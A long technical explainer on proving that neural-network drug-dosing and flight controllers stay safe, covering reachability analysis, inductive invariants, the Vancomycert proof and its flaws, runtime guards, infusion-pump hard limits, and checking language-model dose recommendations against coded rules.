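A proof about a network's output covers only one dose. Treatment lasts days or weeks, and each dose changes the concentration that the network takes as input for the next one. Suppose that injections are given every 12 hours, that half of the invented drug is still in the blood after that time, and that the developer has proved only that the network keeps to the old cap of 1,200 mg. An injection of 1,200 mg adds 24 mg/L. If the system recommends it every time, the concentration peaks at 24 mg/L after the first dose, 36 after the second (12 left over plus 24) and 42 after the third, which is an overdose even though each dose meets the cap.

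To prove that the whole course is safe, the developer has to analyse the network and the patient together, as a closed loop. One way is to compute every state the patient could reach, dose by dose, over a fixed period. The other is to find an invariant, a condition that every further step preserves, so that it holds for all time.

### Computing every state the patient could reach

The reachable set contains every state that a system can reach from a given range of starting states. For example, the dosing network from the earlier sections computes dose = 45 × P − 20 × Q. With a perfect sensor and a concentration c of up to 20 mg/L, it recommends 1400 − 25c mg, which adds 28 − 0.5c mg/L. The concentration after the injection is therefore 28 + 0.5c mg/L, half of which remains at the next dose. In this example, patients start with between 0 and 10 mg/L.

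| Dose | Before the injection (mg/L) | After the injection (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 | 28 to 33 |
| 2 | 14 to 16.5 | 35 to 36.3 |
| 3 | 17.5 to 18.1 | 36.8 to 37.1 |

The ranges stay below 40 and get narrower, because patients with less drug in their blood receive more.

These ranges are exact, but for realistic systems a tool has to approximate. To be sound, it has to over-approximate, so the computed set includes every state the system can reach and usually some that it cannot. With interval arithmetic, these extra states can prevent a proof. Before the first injection the concentration is between 0 and 10, and the dose adds between 23 and 28. Interval arithmetic adds the two upper ends and gets 38, although the patient who starts at 10 receives the smallest dose and reaches only 33. The computed range before the second injection is then 11.5 to 19, instead of the exact 14 to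 16.5. After the second injection the computed upper bound is 41.25, so the verdict is "unknown", although no patient exceeds 36.3 at that point.

The errors accumulate because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation. The second step has to cover concentrations that no patient has, and it adds an error of its own. In some systems the computed range grows even though the true range does not. For example, if 80% of the drug remained at each new dose and concentrations lay between 20 and 40 mg/L, every step would make the computed range about 1.5 times wider, while the true range shrank to less than a tenth of its width.

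Better tools record how each quantity depends on the starting state, much as bound propagation keeps c as a symbol. They also split the starting range. Here a split at 5 mg/L is enough, and even interval arithmetic then gives no bound above 39.1 mg/L. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of starting variables.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition tests tools on closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results. Four tools took part (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), and the 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025. Each benchmark gives equations for the physical system, one or more networks, a range of starting states and a time horizon between 0.4 and 40 seconds. Five of the benchmarks show the spread of difficulty.

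| Benchmark | Time covered | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 s |
| A robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal (robustly trained network) | 6 s | 30 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| A quadrotor climbs to a set height | 5 s | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
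| A cart balances a pole | 10 s | 500 | CORA proved it, but only for a smaller range of starting states |
| A spacecraft docks within a speed limit | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |

Together, the tools settled every benchmark except the last two, with either a proof or a violation. For the cart, CORA cut the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart's frequent control steps make the over-approximation worse. They attribute the difficulty of the spacecraft benchmark to its nonlinear requirement. The speed limit rises with the distance to the target, and both speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares. CORA's simulations of the spacecraft looked stable, but the reachable set it computed "explodes over time". JuliaReach produced a proof after halving the range of starting speeds.

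The way a network was trained also affected how hard the proof was. The robot benchmark has a second network, trained in the standard way. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the requirement for this network and 2.3 seconds for the one that its developers had trained on whole sets of states.

The verdict can also depend on how a tool models time. In most of these systems the controller acts at fixed intervals, but immrax models the controller as responding continuously. For a simple pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the system met the requirement.

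The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, and Daggitt and colleagues write that tools of this kind rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps. That step limit is a severe restriction for a car. For a patient given one dose every 12 hours, 50 steps would cover 25 days, so checking a limited number of steps may be enough for many treatments if the bounds stay tight.

### A condition that every dose preserves

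A proof for the dosing example covers any number of doses. Its invariant is that the concentration lies between 0 and 40 mg/L.

1. The patient starts with a concentration in this range. This is an assumption about the patient.
2. If the concentration before a dose is c, the network recommends at least 0 mg and at most 2000 − 50c mg, as proved earlier. The injection therefore leaves the concentration between 0 and 40.
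3. Until the next dose the concentration only falls, and it cannot go below zero. It is therefore still in the range when the next dose is due, and step 2 applies again.

This is a proof by induction. It does not depend on how fast the patient clears the drug or how often the doses come, so it also covers a patient with failing kidneys. Step 3 also returns the patient to the operating range, which matters because the proof about the network holds only there.

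The invariant gives less detail than a reachable set. It would hold even for a patient who never received any drug. The reachable sets show that, if half the drug remains when the next dose is given, the pre-dose concentration settles near 18.7 mg/L.

The induction assumes that the drug spreads through the blood immediately. After a patient swallows a pill, the concentration keeps rising for a while, and a second pill taken during that time could raise it further.

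### Vancomycert and the peak after a dose

Sirman and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Vancomycert*. They model a dose that the patient takes by mouth. A dose D produces the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the drug enters the blood, kₑ is the rate at which the body removes it, and V is the volume it spreads through. The concentration starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. At the peak its rate of change is zero, which gives

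peak time = ln(kₐ / kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

Most network verifiers cannot handle exponentials that vary with time. But the ceiling only has to hold at the peak, and at a fixed time the exponentials are just numbers. Daggitt and colleagues, who use the same case study, print a file with the values kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and a ceiling of 30. With these, the peak comes at time 0.25 and adds about 0.0415 × D. If f(c) is the recommended dose at concentration c, the requirement becomes

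c + 0.0415 × f(c) ≤ 30

The dose may therefore be at most about 24 × (30 − c). The limit in the running example, 2000 − 50c, has the same form, since it equals 50 × (40 − c). Both limits are linear in the concentration and the dose, so a network verifier can check them. The exact exponentials may be irrational, so Sirman and colleagues instead give the verifier fractions slightly above and below them.

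The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Its training data came from 50 simulated patients, dosed according to a simple rule every 12 hours for 24 days. Marabou, a solver for neural networks, then proved that the network meets the requirement for concentrations from zero to the ceiling and for ranges of the other four inputs.

A separate proof, in the proof assistant Rocq, extends the result from one dose to repeated doses. It uses induction on the number of doses and assumes that the gap between doses is at least as long as the peak time, so every earlier dose has already peaked when a new one is due.

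1. The earlier doses together give a concentration c, which is at or below the ceiling and can only fall from now on.
2. The new dose adds at most its own peak.
3. Marabou has proved that c plus this peak is at or below the ceiling.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and works for any positive, unequal kₐ and kₑ, whereas Marabou's result holds only for the values it was given.

In Sirman and colleagues' model, the body removes a drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, so the contributions of separate doses add up exactly and the sum includes no safety margin. They are mistaken when they say that adding up the doses overestimates the concentration because the body removes a drug faster when there is more of it.

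### Joining the two proofs

Daggitt and colleagues call the method behind *Vancomycert* compositional. As in their proof about the car in a crosswind, a solver shows that the network meets a requirement ψ, and a proof assistant shows that any controller that meets ψ keeps the whole system safe. The second proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so a developer who retrains the network only has to run the solver again. The induction for the running example has the same structure, where ψ requires that f(c) ≤ 2000 − 50c and that doses are never negative.

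The language Vehicle passes ψ to both tools. Daggitt and colleagues used all four proof assistants that Vehicle supports to prove the car safe in a crosswind, but only Rocq for the antibiotic proof, which needs a library of theorems about derivatives and exponentials. Agda's standard library, by comparison, lacks even a standard representation of real numbers.

Vehicle writes the solver's unchecked results into the file it generates for Rocq as axioms, which Rocq accepts without proof. The theorem therefore also depends on Vehicle having translated those results correctly. Vehicle keeps a digital fingerprint of the network file so it can detect whether someone has swapped the network since the solver ran. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a certified checker for Marabou's proofs, which could eventually allow checked results to replace the axioms.

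A technical limit of Marabou also changed the specification. To prove that a quantity is at most 30, a solver looks for a case where it is strictly greater than 30, and Marabou does not accept strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore asked for "less than" instead of "at most". At a concentration of exactly 30 this is impossible to satisfy, because even a dose of zero leaves the concentration at 30. They divided the requirement in two:

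- Up to 99% of the ceiling, the concentration plus the new peak must be strictly below the ceiling.
- From 99% upwards, the dose must be less than 0.001, which they count as zero.

The researchers likewise replaced the requirement that doses are never negative with one that they are always positive, and met it by adding a small constant to the network's output. At the ceiling, the network therefore recommends a tiny dose, while the theorem requires a dose of exactly zero. The amount is clinically irrelevant, but the theorem applies to the running system only if its software rounds such doses down to zero.

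### What the Vancomycert theorem leaves out

According to the printed theorem, the total concentration never exceeds the ceiling if the initial concentration is at or below it. But the theorem's definition of "total concentration" includes only the doses that the controller has given. The initial concentration helps determine the first dose, but from the second dose on, even the concentration fed to the network includes only the controller's own doses.

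In the running example, suppose a patient arrives with 30 mg/L of the drug in their blood from treatment elsewhere, and half of it remains after 12 hours.

| | Counting all the drug | Counting only the system's doses |
|---|---|---|
| After a first dose of 450 mg | 39 mg/L | 9 mg/L |
| Before the second dose | 19.5 mg/L | 4.5 mg/L |
| Second dose, if the network reads 4.5 | 1,287.5 mg | 1,287.5 mg |
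| After the second dose | 45.25 mg/L | 30.25 mg/L |

The patient gets an overdose even though the total on the right stays below 40, as a theorem of this form guarantees. A system that measured the blood would get a reading of 19.5 and recommend 912.5 mg, for a safe total of 37.75 mg/L. The fault is therefore in how the theorem is stated, not necessarily in the device.

The theorem can be corrected by adding a term to the total for the drug already present when treatment starts, c₀ × e^(−kₑt), and using the new total as the network's input. This term only decreases over time, so the same induction works. The corrected theorem would also need to assume that no earlier dose is still being absorbed when treatment starts.

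The operating range is another problem, because a patient may leave it by recovering. Marabou checked white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre and temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, and many healthy people have lower counts. The theorem assumes these inputs stay fixed, so it doesn't show that they remain in the range. The induction shows that the concentration is back in the range before each dose, but it would have to show the same for every input that changes.

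The model also does not fit how doctors use vancomycin. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* states that the body absorbs the drug poorly by mouth. A US drug label published by the FDA says that oral vancomycin is not approved for infections of the blood, heart lining, skin, bone or lungs "because it is not effective". Doctors give it through a vein for these infections and by mouth for infections of the gut, where *Vancomycin Insights*, a review of the drug, notes that it reaches high levels without entering the bloodstream. *An elderly woman with 'Red Man Syndrome' in association with oral vancomycin*, a case report, cites one exception, a girl with no kidneys and an inflamed bowel whose blood level reached 34 mg/L on oral doses.

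The method itself would survive a change to infusions. With a steady infusion lasting time T, the model's concentration peaks at the end, at

D × (1 − e^(−kₑT)) / (kₑ × V × T)

This is still a fixed number times the dose, so the requirement stays linear and the induction still works. Sirman and colleagues say their proof applies to any drug taken by mouth. A drug that the gut absorbs well would have been a better match for the proof.

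The numbers in the printed file are not realistic either. With its dosing interval of 2, less than 1% of a dose's peak concentration remains when the next dose is due, so the simulated doses hardly build up, although build-up is the reason for having a theorem about many doses. According to *Recent Advances in the Development of Semisynthetic Glycopeptide Antibiotics*, vancomycin has a half-life of 6 to 12 hours in healthy adults, so a quarter to a half would remain after 12 hours.

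The file gives no unit for the ceiling of 30. Sirman and colleagues state concentrations in millimoles per litre, and in that unit the ceiling would be about 43,000 mg/L. That is some 700 times the average of about 63 mg/L that Pfizer reports just after a standard infusion of 1 gram. If the unit is meant to be mg/L, the ceiling is less than half that normal peak.

Finally, nobody has evaluated how well the network treats patients, as Sirman and colleagues acknowledge. They say they built it to show that a network could meet the specification. The theorem sets no minimum level, so it is not evidence of how well the treatment works.

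### Starting from an existing safety proof

In some fields, engineers already have a proof of which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that transfers such a proof to a neural network. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state. For the dosing example, the envelope would allow any dose from 0 to 2000 − 50c. For a car following another, it might always allow full braking, but allow acceleration only when the gap is large enough.

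1. Someone proves that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for all time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.
2. VerSAILLE derives a requirement for the network, which is that in every state covered by the invariant, the network's action lies within the envelope.
3. A solver checks the network against this requirement. If it succeeds, the safety proof for the envelope also holds for the network.

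*Vancomycert* divides the work in the same way, but Sirman and colleagues had to construct their invariant from scratch. Teuber and colleagues, however, joined the solver's result to the safety proof on paper, which is the step that Vehicle automates.

Requirements derived from physics are often nonlinear. A car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that replaces curves with straight pieces, runs a solver for linear requirements, and then checks each region of apparent counterexamples against the exact formula. For the aircraft networks described below, the tool divided the problem into about 19,000 separate questions, whereas a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

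The researchers tested the method on networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each previous piece of advice has its own network of 270 ReLU neurons. The envelope came from earlier research on the collision avoidance system ACAS X. They considered intruders in level flight, at any relative height up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds away. They left out the advice "clear of conflict", as the earlier research had.

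The networks used after the advice "do not climb" or "do not descend" are safe. Each proof took about 20 minutes and holds for all future time if the encounter starts in a state covered by the invariant. The other six networks are unsafe. In one counterexample, the network first advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses this to a descent at the same rate. Six seconds later, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for "do not climb" and "do not descend" as well.

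ARCH-COMP includes a similar problem with smaller networks, but its proofs cover only ten seconds and starting relative heights within a 4-foot band. The results also depend on how the pilot responds. At one starting speed, the tools proved safety for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation for a pilot who always chooses the worst one.

Teuber and colleagues' tool listed every region that contains counterexamples for each of the six unsafe networks, which had between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions each. A developer can use this list to retrain the network or to decide where a different controller has to take over.

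## Enforcing the limit while the system runs

A developer who cannot prove that a network keeps to its limit can put a guard between the network and the patient. Only the guard needs a proof, because it controls the final dose whatever the network recommends.

For a network that recommends a dose f(c) at concentration c, the simplest guard outputs

min(f(c), 2000 − 50c)

At 20 mg/L, the guard cuts the dose of the faulty network (the one with a first weight of 55) from 1,100 to 1,000 mg, just as a built-in layer would. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds either one, so the output meets the limit whatever f is, regardless of the network's size or any retraining. If the guard also turns negative doses into zero, the induction from the previous section applies, and the concentration stays at or below 40 mg/L throughout treatment.

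Unlike a built-in layer, a guard is separate code that a reviewer can approve once. It has to handle anything the network might output, including "not a number", the value software uses for the result of an operation such as 0/0. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so a guard written as "if the dose is above the limit, use the limit" would let it through.

The guard guarantees only that the drug level stays within the limit. When a patient's level is between about 13.3 and 40 mg/L, the faulty network always recommends more than the limit permits, so the guard gives the largest permitted dose and the patient ends up at exactly 40 mg/L, the edge of toxicity. The original network would have taken a patient at 20 mg/L to 38 mg/L.

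### Five kinds of guard

The table shows what five guards do with the faulty network's recommendations, assuming a perfect sensor.

| Guard | Dose at 20 mg/L | Dose at 30 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 mg | 550 mg |
| Fixed cap of 1,200 mg | 1,100 mg | 550 mg |
| Cap that depends on the concentration | 1,000 mg | 500 mg |
| Switch to a backup rule, 35 × (40 − c) | 700 mg | 350 mg |
| Shield with cells 5 mg/L wide | 750 mg | 250 mg |
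| Barrier function with γ = 0.9 | 900 mg | 450 mg |

A fixed dose cap uses no patient data, so a sensor error can't affect it. It blocks gross errors but allows both of these overdoses. A cap that depends on the drug concentration blocks them, but it requires a concentration reading and an equation for how much a dose raises the concentration.

The Simplex architecture switches between two controllers. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which one controller is a neural network and the other is a simple backup. The backup comes with a proof that it keeps the system safe when it takes over in any state within a "recoverable region". Before each action, a decision module predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is outside the recoverable region, the backup acts instead.

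Phan and colleagues give the example of a small rover that drives among obstacles, with a backup controller that brakes. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a centimetre for gaps between the sensors gives 0.41 metres. The module switches to the backup if the next step at top speed would bring the rover closer than that to an obstacle. This happened in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until someone re-enabled the main controller, whereas Phan and colleagues' version hands control back once the rover is well clear of obstacles.

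A shield is a list of permitted actions for every state, which the developer computes in advance from a model:

1. Divide the possible states into cells, and mark every cell that contains an unsafe state.
2. Mark any cell from which every action could lead to a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. For each remaining cell, list the actions that cannot lead to a marked cell.

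While the system runs, the shield replaces any action that is not on the list of permitted actions. It has to treat every patient in a cell as if they were the worst case in that cell. A patient at 20 mg/L shares a cell with one at almost 25 mg/L, so the largest dose permitted for either is 750 mg. Smaller cells rule out fewer safe doses, but the number of cells multiplies with each variable in the model.

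A control barrier function h measures how much room is left before the limit. It is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The guard permits an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. For the dose limit, h is 40 − c, and the condition becomes

dose ≤ γ × (2000 − 50c)

With γ = 1, this is the concentration-dependent cap again. With γ = 0.9, a dose may use up at most 90% of the remaining room. The original network satisfies this everywhere, because its dose never exceeds 45 × (40 − c), which equals 0.9 × (2000 − 50c). For systems that change continuously, h must never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value, so it cannot drop below zero.

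When an action breaks the condition, the guard searches for the nearest one that satisfies it. The main difficulty is finding a function h for which such an action always exists. The guarantee also depends on the model on which h is based. Phan and colleagues note that one similar filter offers no formal guarantee because its approximation of the constraint is learned from data.

### Acting while a safe action still exists

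The invented drug is easy to guard because after an injection its concentration can only fall, so giving nothing is always safe. Suppose instead that the drug comes as a pill, and that a patient at 30 mg/L has just swallowed 750 mg. The reading is still within the limit, but the pill could add up to 15 mg/L, and no later decision can undo the dose. A guard that checks only the current reading would act too late. Step 2 of the shield calculation finds such states, provided the model includes the drug that has been swallowed but not yet absorbed.

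Insulin poses the same problem. Too much of it drives blood glucose dangerously low. A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the strongest correction available is to stop the pump.

In a 2019 experiment with a simulated artificial pancreas, which measures glucose and delivers insulin automatically, Phan and colleagues used stopping the pump as the backup. A state counted as recoverable if stopping the pump then would keep glucose from falling below 4 mmol/L. They deliberately undertrained the network and ran it from 10,000 random starting states. The guard switched to the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs, and each time the network received further training while the backup was in control. The guard did not switch to the backup in any later run. On a separate set of 1,000 starting states, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time, while the retrained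 network never did.

The experiment assumed a linear model of the patient and full knowledge of the patient's state, including insulin levels that a glucose sensor does not measure. The guard also protected only against low glucose, since stopping the pump cannot lower high glucose.

In *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019) searched for a simple insulin controller with at least a 95% probability of being safe. They defined safety as keeping glucose between 4 and 16 mmol/L for 24 hours with three meals of random size, and ending the day close to the target. The 99% confidence interval for the best controller they found ran from 94.2% to 99.2%, so they narrowly failed to establish that it met the 95% requirement.

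### The Glycemic Safety Tube

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, built the limits into an insulin controller with no learned component. As glucose rises from 125 to 180 mg/dL, the controller raises its target for insulin action from zero to a maximum. A second stage turns this into a target for insulin in the blood, and a third sets the pump, which can deliver at most 144 milliunits per minute. Their theorem states that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL for all time, under these assumptions:

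- A three-variable model describes the patient, with parameters in known ranges.
- Meals add glucose to the blood no faster than a known rate.
- The controller's estimates of glucose and insulin have bounded errors.
- The controller starts close enough to its targets, and its settings satisfy six inequalities.

Singh and colleagues set the error bounds at three standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed, about one in 370 would fall outside those bounds.

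The inequalities are hard to satisfy. At 70 mg/dL the pump is off, and the body's tendency to raise glucose has to outweigh the insulin that is still acting. For a patient with the paper's average parameters and a normal level of 80 mg/dL, this requires 0.028 × 10 > r × 70, where r is the remaining insulin action, so r must be below 0.004 per minute. Another inequality then limits the change in the target for insulin action to less than 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.0001 per minute, each minute.

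If a meal can add 3.6 mg/dL of glucose a minute, the target must be able to reach at least 3.6/180 = 0.02, which takes 200 minutes at that pace. After a large meal, glucose can climb from 125 to 180 mg/dL in much less time, so the theorem appears to cover only slow rises. Singh and colleagues don't report a numerical check that their settings satisfy the inequalities.

The simulations are better evidence of how the controller performs. In 300 three-day runs based on the three-variable model, with varied patients and meals, glucose never left the range. In a separate comparison on two simulated patients, the controller also kept glucose in range 100% of the time. A conventional controller with a barrier-function guard kept it in range 96.9% and 98.5% of the time, with glucose rising above 180 mg/dL after meals. A predictive controller without such a theorem also achieved 100% for both patients,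 but needed much more computation.

Singh and colleagues then tried their controller on six virtual patients in a more realistic simulator with 13 variables. With three meals a day, glucose was in range 93.4% of the time, above it 6.6%, and never below it. The theorem does not cover that simulator. The theorem also leaves out the time insulin takes to get from under the skin into the blood, a delay that makes it harder for the controller to act early enough.

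### A lookup table behind the aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu networks replaced a lookup table that lists the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid, so developers can find exactly where the networks give the wrong advice. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks agreed with the table at 92% to 99% of the points where it advises no turn, but at only 57% to 70% of the points where it advises a turn, which are the encounters where the advice matters most.

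In 2021 researchers proposed a hybrid that keeps the part of the table that the network gets wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe how it works:

1. Divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines.
2. For each box, use a verifier to check that all the advice the network can give there is consistent with the table.
3. Store the table's entries for every box where the check does not succeed. This store is the "safety net".
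4. In flight, look in the safety net first, and use the network only if the input is not there.

An "unknown" verdict is harmless here because it only adds a box to the store. The 2021 study checked 304,000 boxes with bound propagation and passed the undecided boxes to exact solvers such as Reluplex. It covered only one pair of aircraft speeds, and only aircraft already at the same height.

Christensen and colleagues built their own version for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the errors.

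| System | Points the networks get right | Networks | Stored table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both fit on current aircraft computers, but a full table would not, because it takes at least 4 gigabytes. A poor network makes the hybrid larger but no less correct. The guarantee is narrower than in 2021 because it holds only at the grid points, not across whole boxes. The software rounds every input to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. The demonstration also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions for turns would take about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792.

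The hybrid is guaranteed to agree with the table, so it repeats any mistake in the table. Boniol and colleagues achieved the same agreement without a network by compressing the table without loss, using a diagram that stores identical parts of a decision tree only once. One of the five tables, with nearly 90 million entries, became a diagram of 483,638 nodes. When a complete set of correct answers already exists, an approver should ask what the network adds.

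### How hard limits work in hospitals

Hospitals have long used the simplest kind of guard. A smart infusion pump contains a drug library with dose limits, and it checks the nurse's settings against them before starting the infusion. If the dose is outside a soft limit, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override. If it is outside a hard limit, the nurse must change the settings or stop using the library.

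*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses used the drug library for 96% of them. These infusions produced about 33 alerts per 100, only 2.5 of them from hard limits. Nurses overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. The study reports about one "good catch" for every 35 infusions, with 68% of catches coming from hard limits. But it counts every hard-limit alert as a catch, and its data cannot show whether the original settings would have harmed anyone. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

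In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) examined three years of continuous infusions for newborns at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, with more than 370,000 starts. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Of the 20 attempts the researchers reviewed, 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had probably set a high rate to fill the tubing faster. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but cancelled or reprogrammed 2,093 infusions after such an alert.

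A pump's hard limit works only if nurses use the drug library. In Cincinnati, nurses ran 13% of infusions in a basic mode that bypasses the library, partly because it lacked many of the fluids they needed. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (2023), a review, cites a study in which departments outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time. A guard for a dosing network needs to be impossible to bypass, or staff will bypass it when it hinders their work.

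Prescribing software shows a similar difference between warnings and hard stops. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 123,914 prescriptions that the software at a Shanghai hospital flagged in 2024.

| What the software required | Share of flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a reminder) | 0.99% |
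| A change or a written reason | 54.2% |
| A change | 96.91% |

The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so strictness may not explain the whole difference. The rules themselves also mattered. From January to March, the software flagged two to four doses of one nasal spray each month. After pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, the software flagged 3,022 doses in May.

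### What a guard can cost the patient

A guard has to assume the worst case, so it also changes doses that would have been safe. Suppose the sensor can be off by 2 mg/L, and the guard enforces the stricter limit of 1900 − 50m for a reading m. At a reading of 30, the original network recommends 450 mg and the guard cuts this to 400. If the reading is accurate, 450 mg would have taken the patient to only 39 mg/L. The guard cuts every dose for readings between 20 and 38. A larger allowance for error would protect against a less accurate sensor, but it would also reduce more safe doses.

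If the guard and the network use the same sensor, one fault can make both fail. Suppose the sensor sticks at 10 mg/L while the true concentration is 35 mg/L. The network recommends 1,150 mg, the guard permits up to 1,400 mg, and the dose raises the patient's concentration to 58 mg/L. A limit on the total dose in 24 hours, based on the pump's own record, would give some protection without relying on the blood reading.

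A guard can also affect what the network learns. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum, with a guard that replaced every unrecoverable action. When the controllers learned only from the replacements, they proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that were penalized for their own unrecoverable actions never proposed one. A developer who trains a network behind a guard should therefore record the actions the network proposes, and test the network in simulation without the guard.

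Withholding treatment can be as dangerous as giving too much. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a nearly hard stop for clinicians who ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the 38-fold overdose. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none of them came to harm.

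The safest fallback depends on the drug. Stopping the pump protects a patient from too much insulin, but stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure may endanger the patient. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (2026) suggests that an automatic system for such drugs could instead fall back to a fixed infusion rate within set limits and sound an alarm for staff.

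## Language models that recommend doses

A guard on a numerical controller compares the recommended dose with a limit. A large language model recommends doses in sentences, such as "Give 900 mg now and check the level before the next dose." Before a guard can make the same comparison, software has to extract the dose, its unit and the patient details that determine the limit. A proof can cover the guard's comparison but not the extraction of these values from text.

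### Why a proof about the model itself is out of reach

The dosing network in *Vancomycert* has about 9,000 weights and biases. The models in a radiology study described below have 4 billion to 32 billion. GPT-2 is much smaller than those models, and existing proofs about it cover one layer at a time.

Other obstacles would remain even with a faster verifier. A language model accepts any text, which it reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. As with camera images, nobody can write a formula that separates the realistic ones from the rest. Proving local robustness around individual prompts would not help much, because a small change to a text can change its meaning. For example, "5 mg" and "5 mcg" differ by one letter, but the first dose is 1,000 times the second.

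There is also no formula for a correct answer. The right reply to a dosing question may be a dose, a request for a blood test or advice to stop the drug, and good clinicians may disagree about which is right. Developers therefore prove narrower things about the software around the model: that its output has a fixed form, that a recommendation agrees with written rules, or that no order outside the limits can go through.

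### Fixing the form of the output

A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. A developer can write a grammar that defines the permitted outputs and have the software assign zero probability to any token that would break it. For the invented drug, the grammar might require a drug name from the hospital's list, a whole number from 0 to 1,200, the unit "mg" and a closing bracket.

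Every completed output then has this form, whatever the prompt contains. The guarantee depends only on the software that removes tokens, so the proof does not get harder as the model grows. The software can also calculate the maximum dose for a particular patient and put it in the grammar. It should reject any output without the closing bracket, because a length limit could cut a dose of 600 to 60.

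A grammar can force the model to give a bad answer. If the grammar has no option such as "ask a clinician", the model has to output a dose even when the prompt leaves out the patient's weight.

### Checking one recommendation against coded rules

Suppose the hospital has three rules for the invented drug:

- Rule A: the dose is at most 1,200 mg.
- Rule B: the dose is at most 15 mg per kg of body weight.
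- Rule C: if kidney function is below 50 mL/min, the dose is at most 10 mg per kg.

(Kidney function here is the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of waste each minute.) A check then works like this:

1. The language model writes: "This patient weighs 60 kg and has a kidney function of 40 mL/min. Give 900 mg now."
2. An extraction program, often another language model, records the drug, a dose of 900, the unit mg, a weight of 60 kg and a kidney function of 40 mL/min.
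3. A solver checks whether these facts and the three rules can all be true together. Rules A and B allow 900 mg, but rule C allows only 600 mg, so they cannot.
4. The solver returns the statements that conflict, which are the dose, the weight, the kidney function and rule C.
5. The software blocks the recommendation and reports that rule C failed and that the maximum is 600 mg.

A few lines of ordinary code could do the same when every value is filled in, but a solver is more useful when one is missing. If the text did not mention kidney function, the solver would find that 900 mg is allowed at 80 mL/min and forbidden at 40 mL/min, so the software could prompt for that value.

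### When the translation is wrong

Suppose the hospital also uses a drug with a maximum dose of 200 micrograms (mcg). The language model recommends 100 mg, but the extraction program records 100 mcg. The solver correctly proves that 100 is at most 200, but a nurse who follows the model's text would give 500 times the maximum dose.

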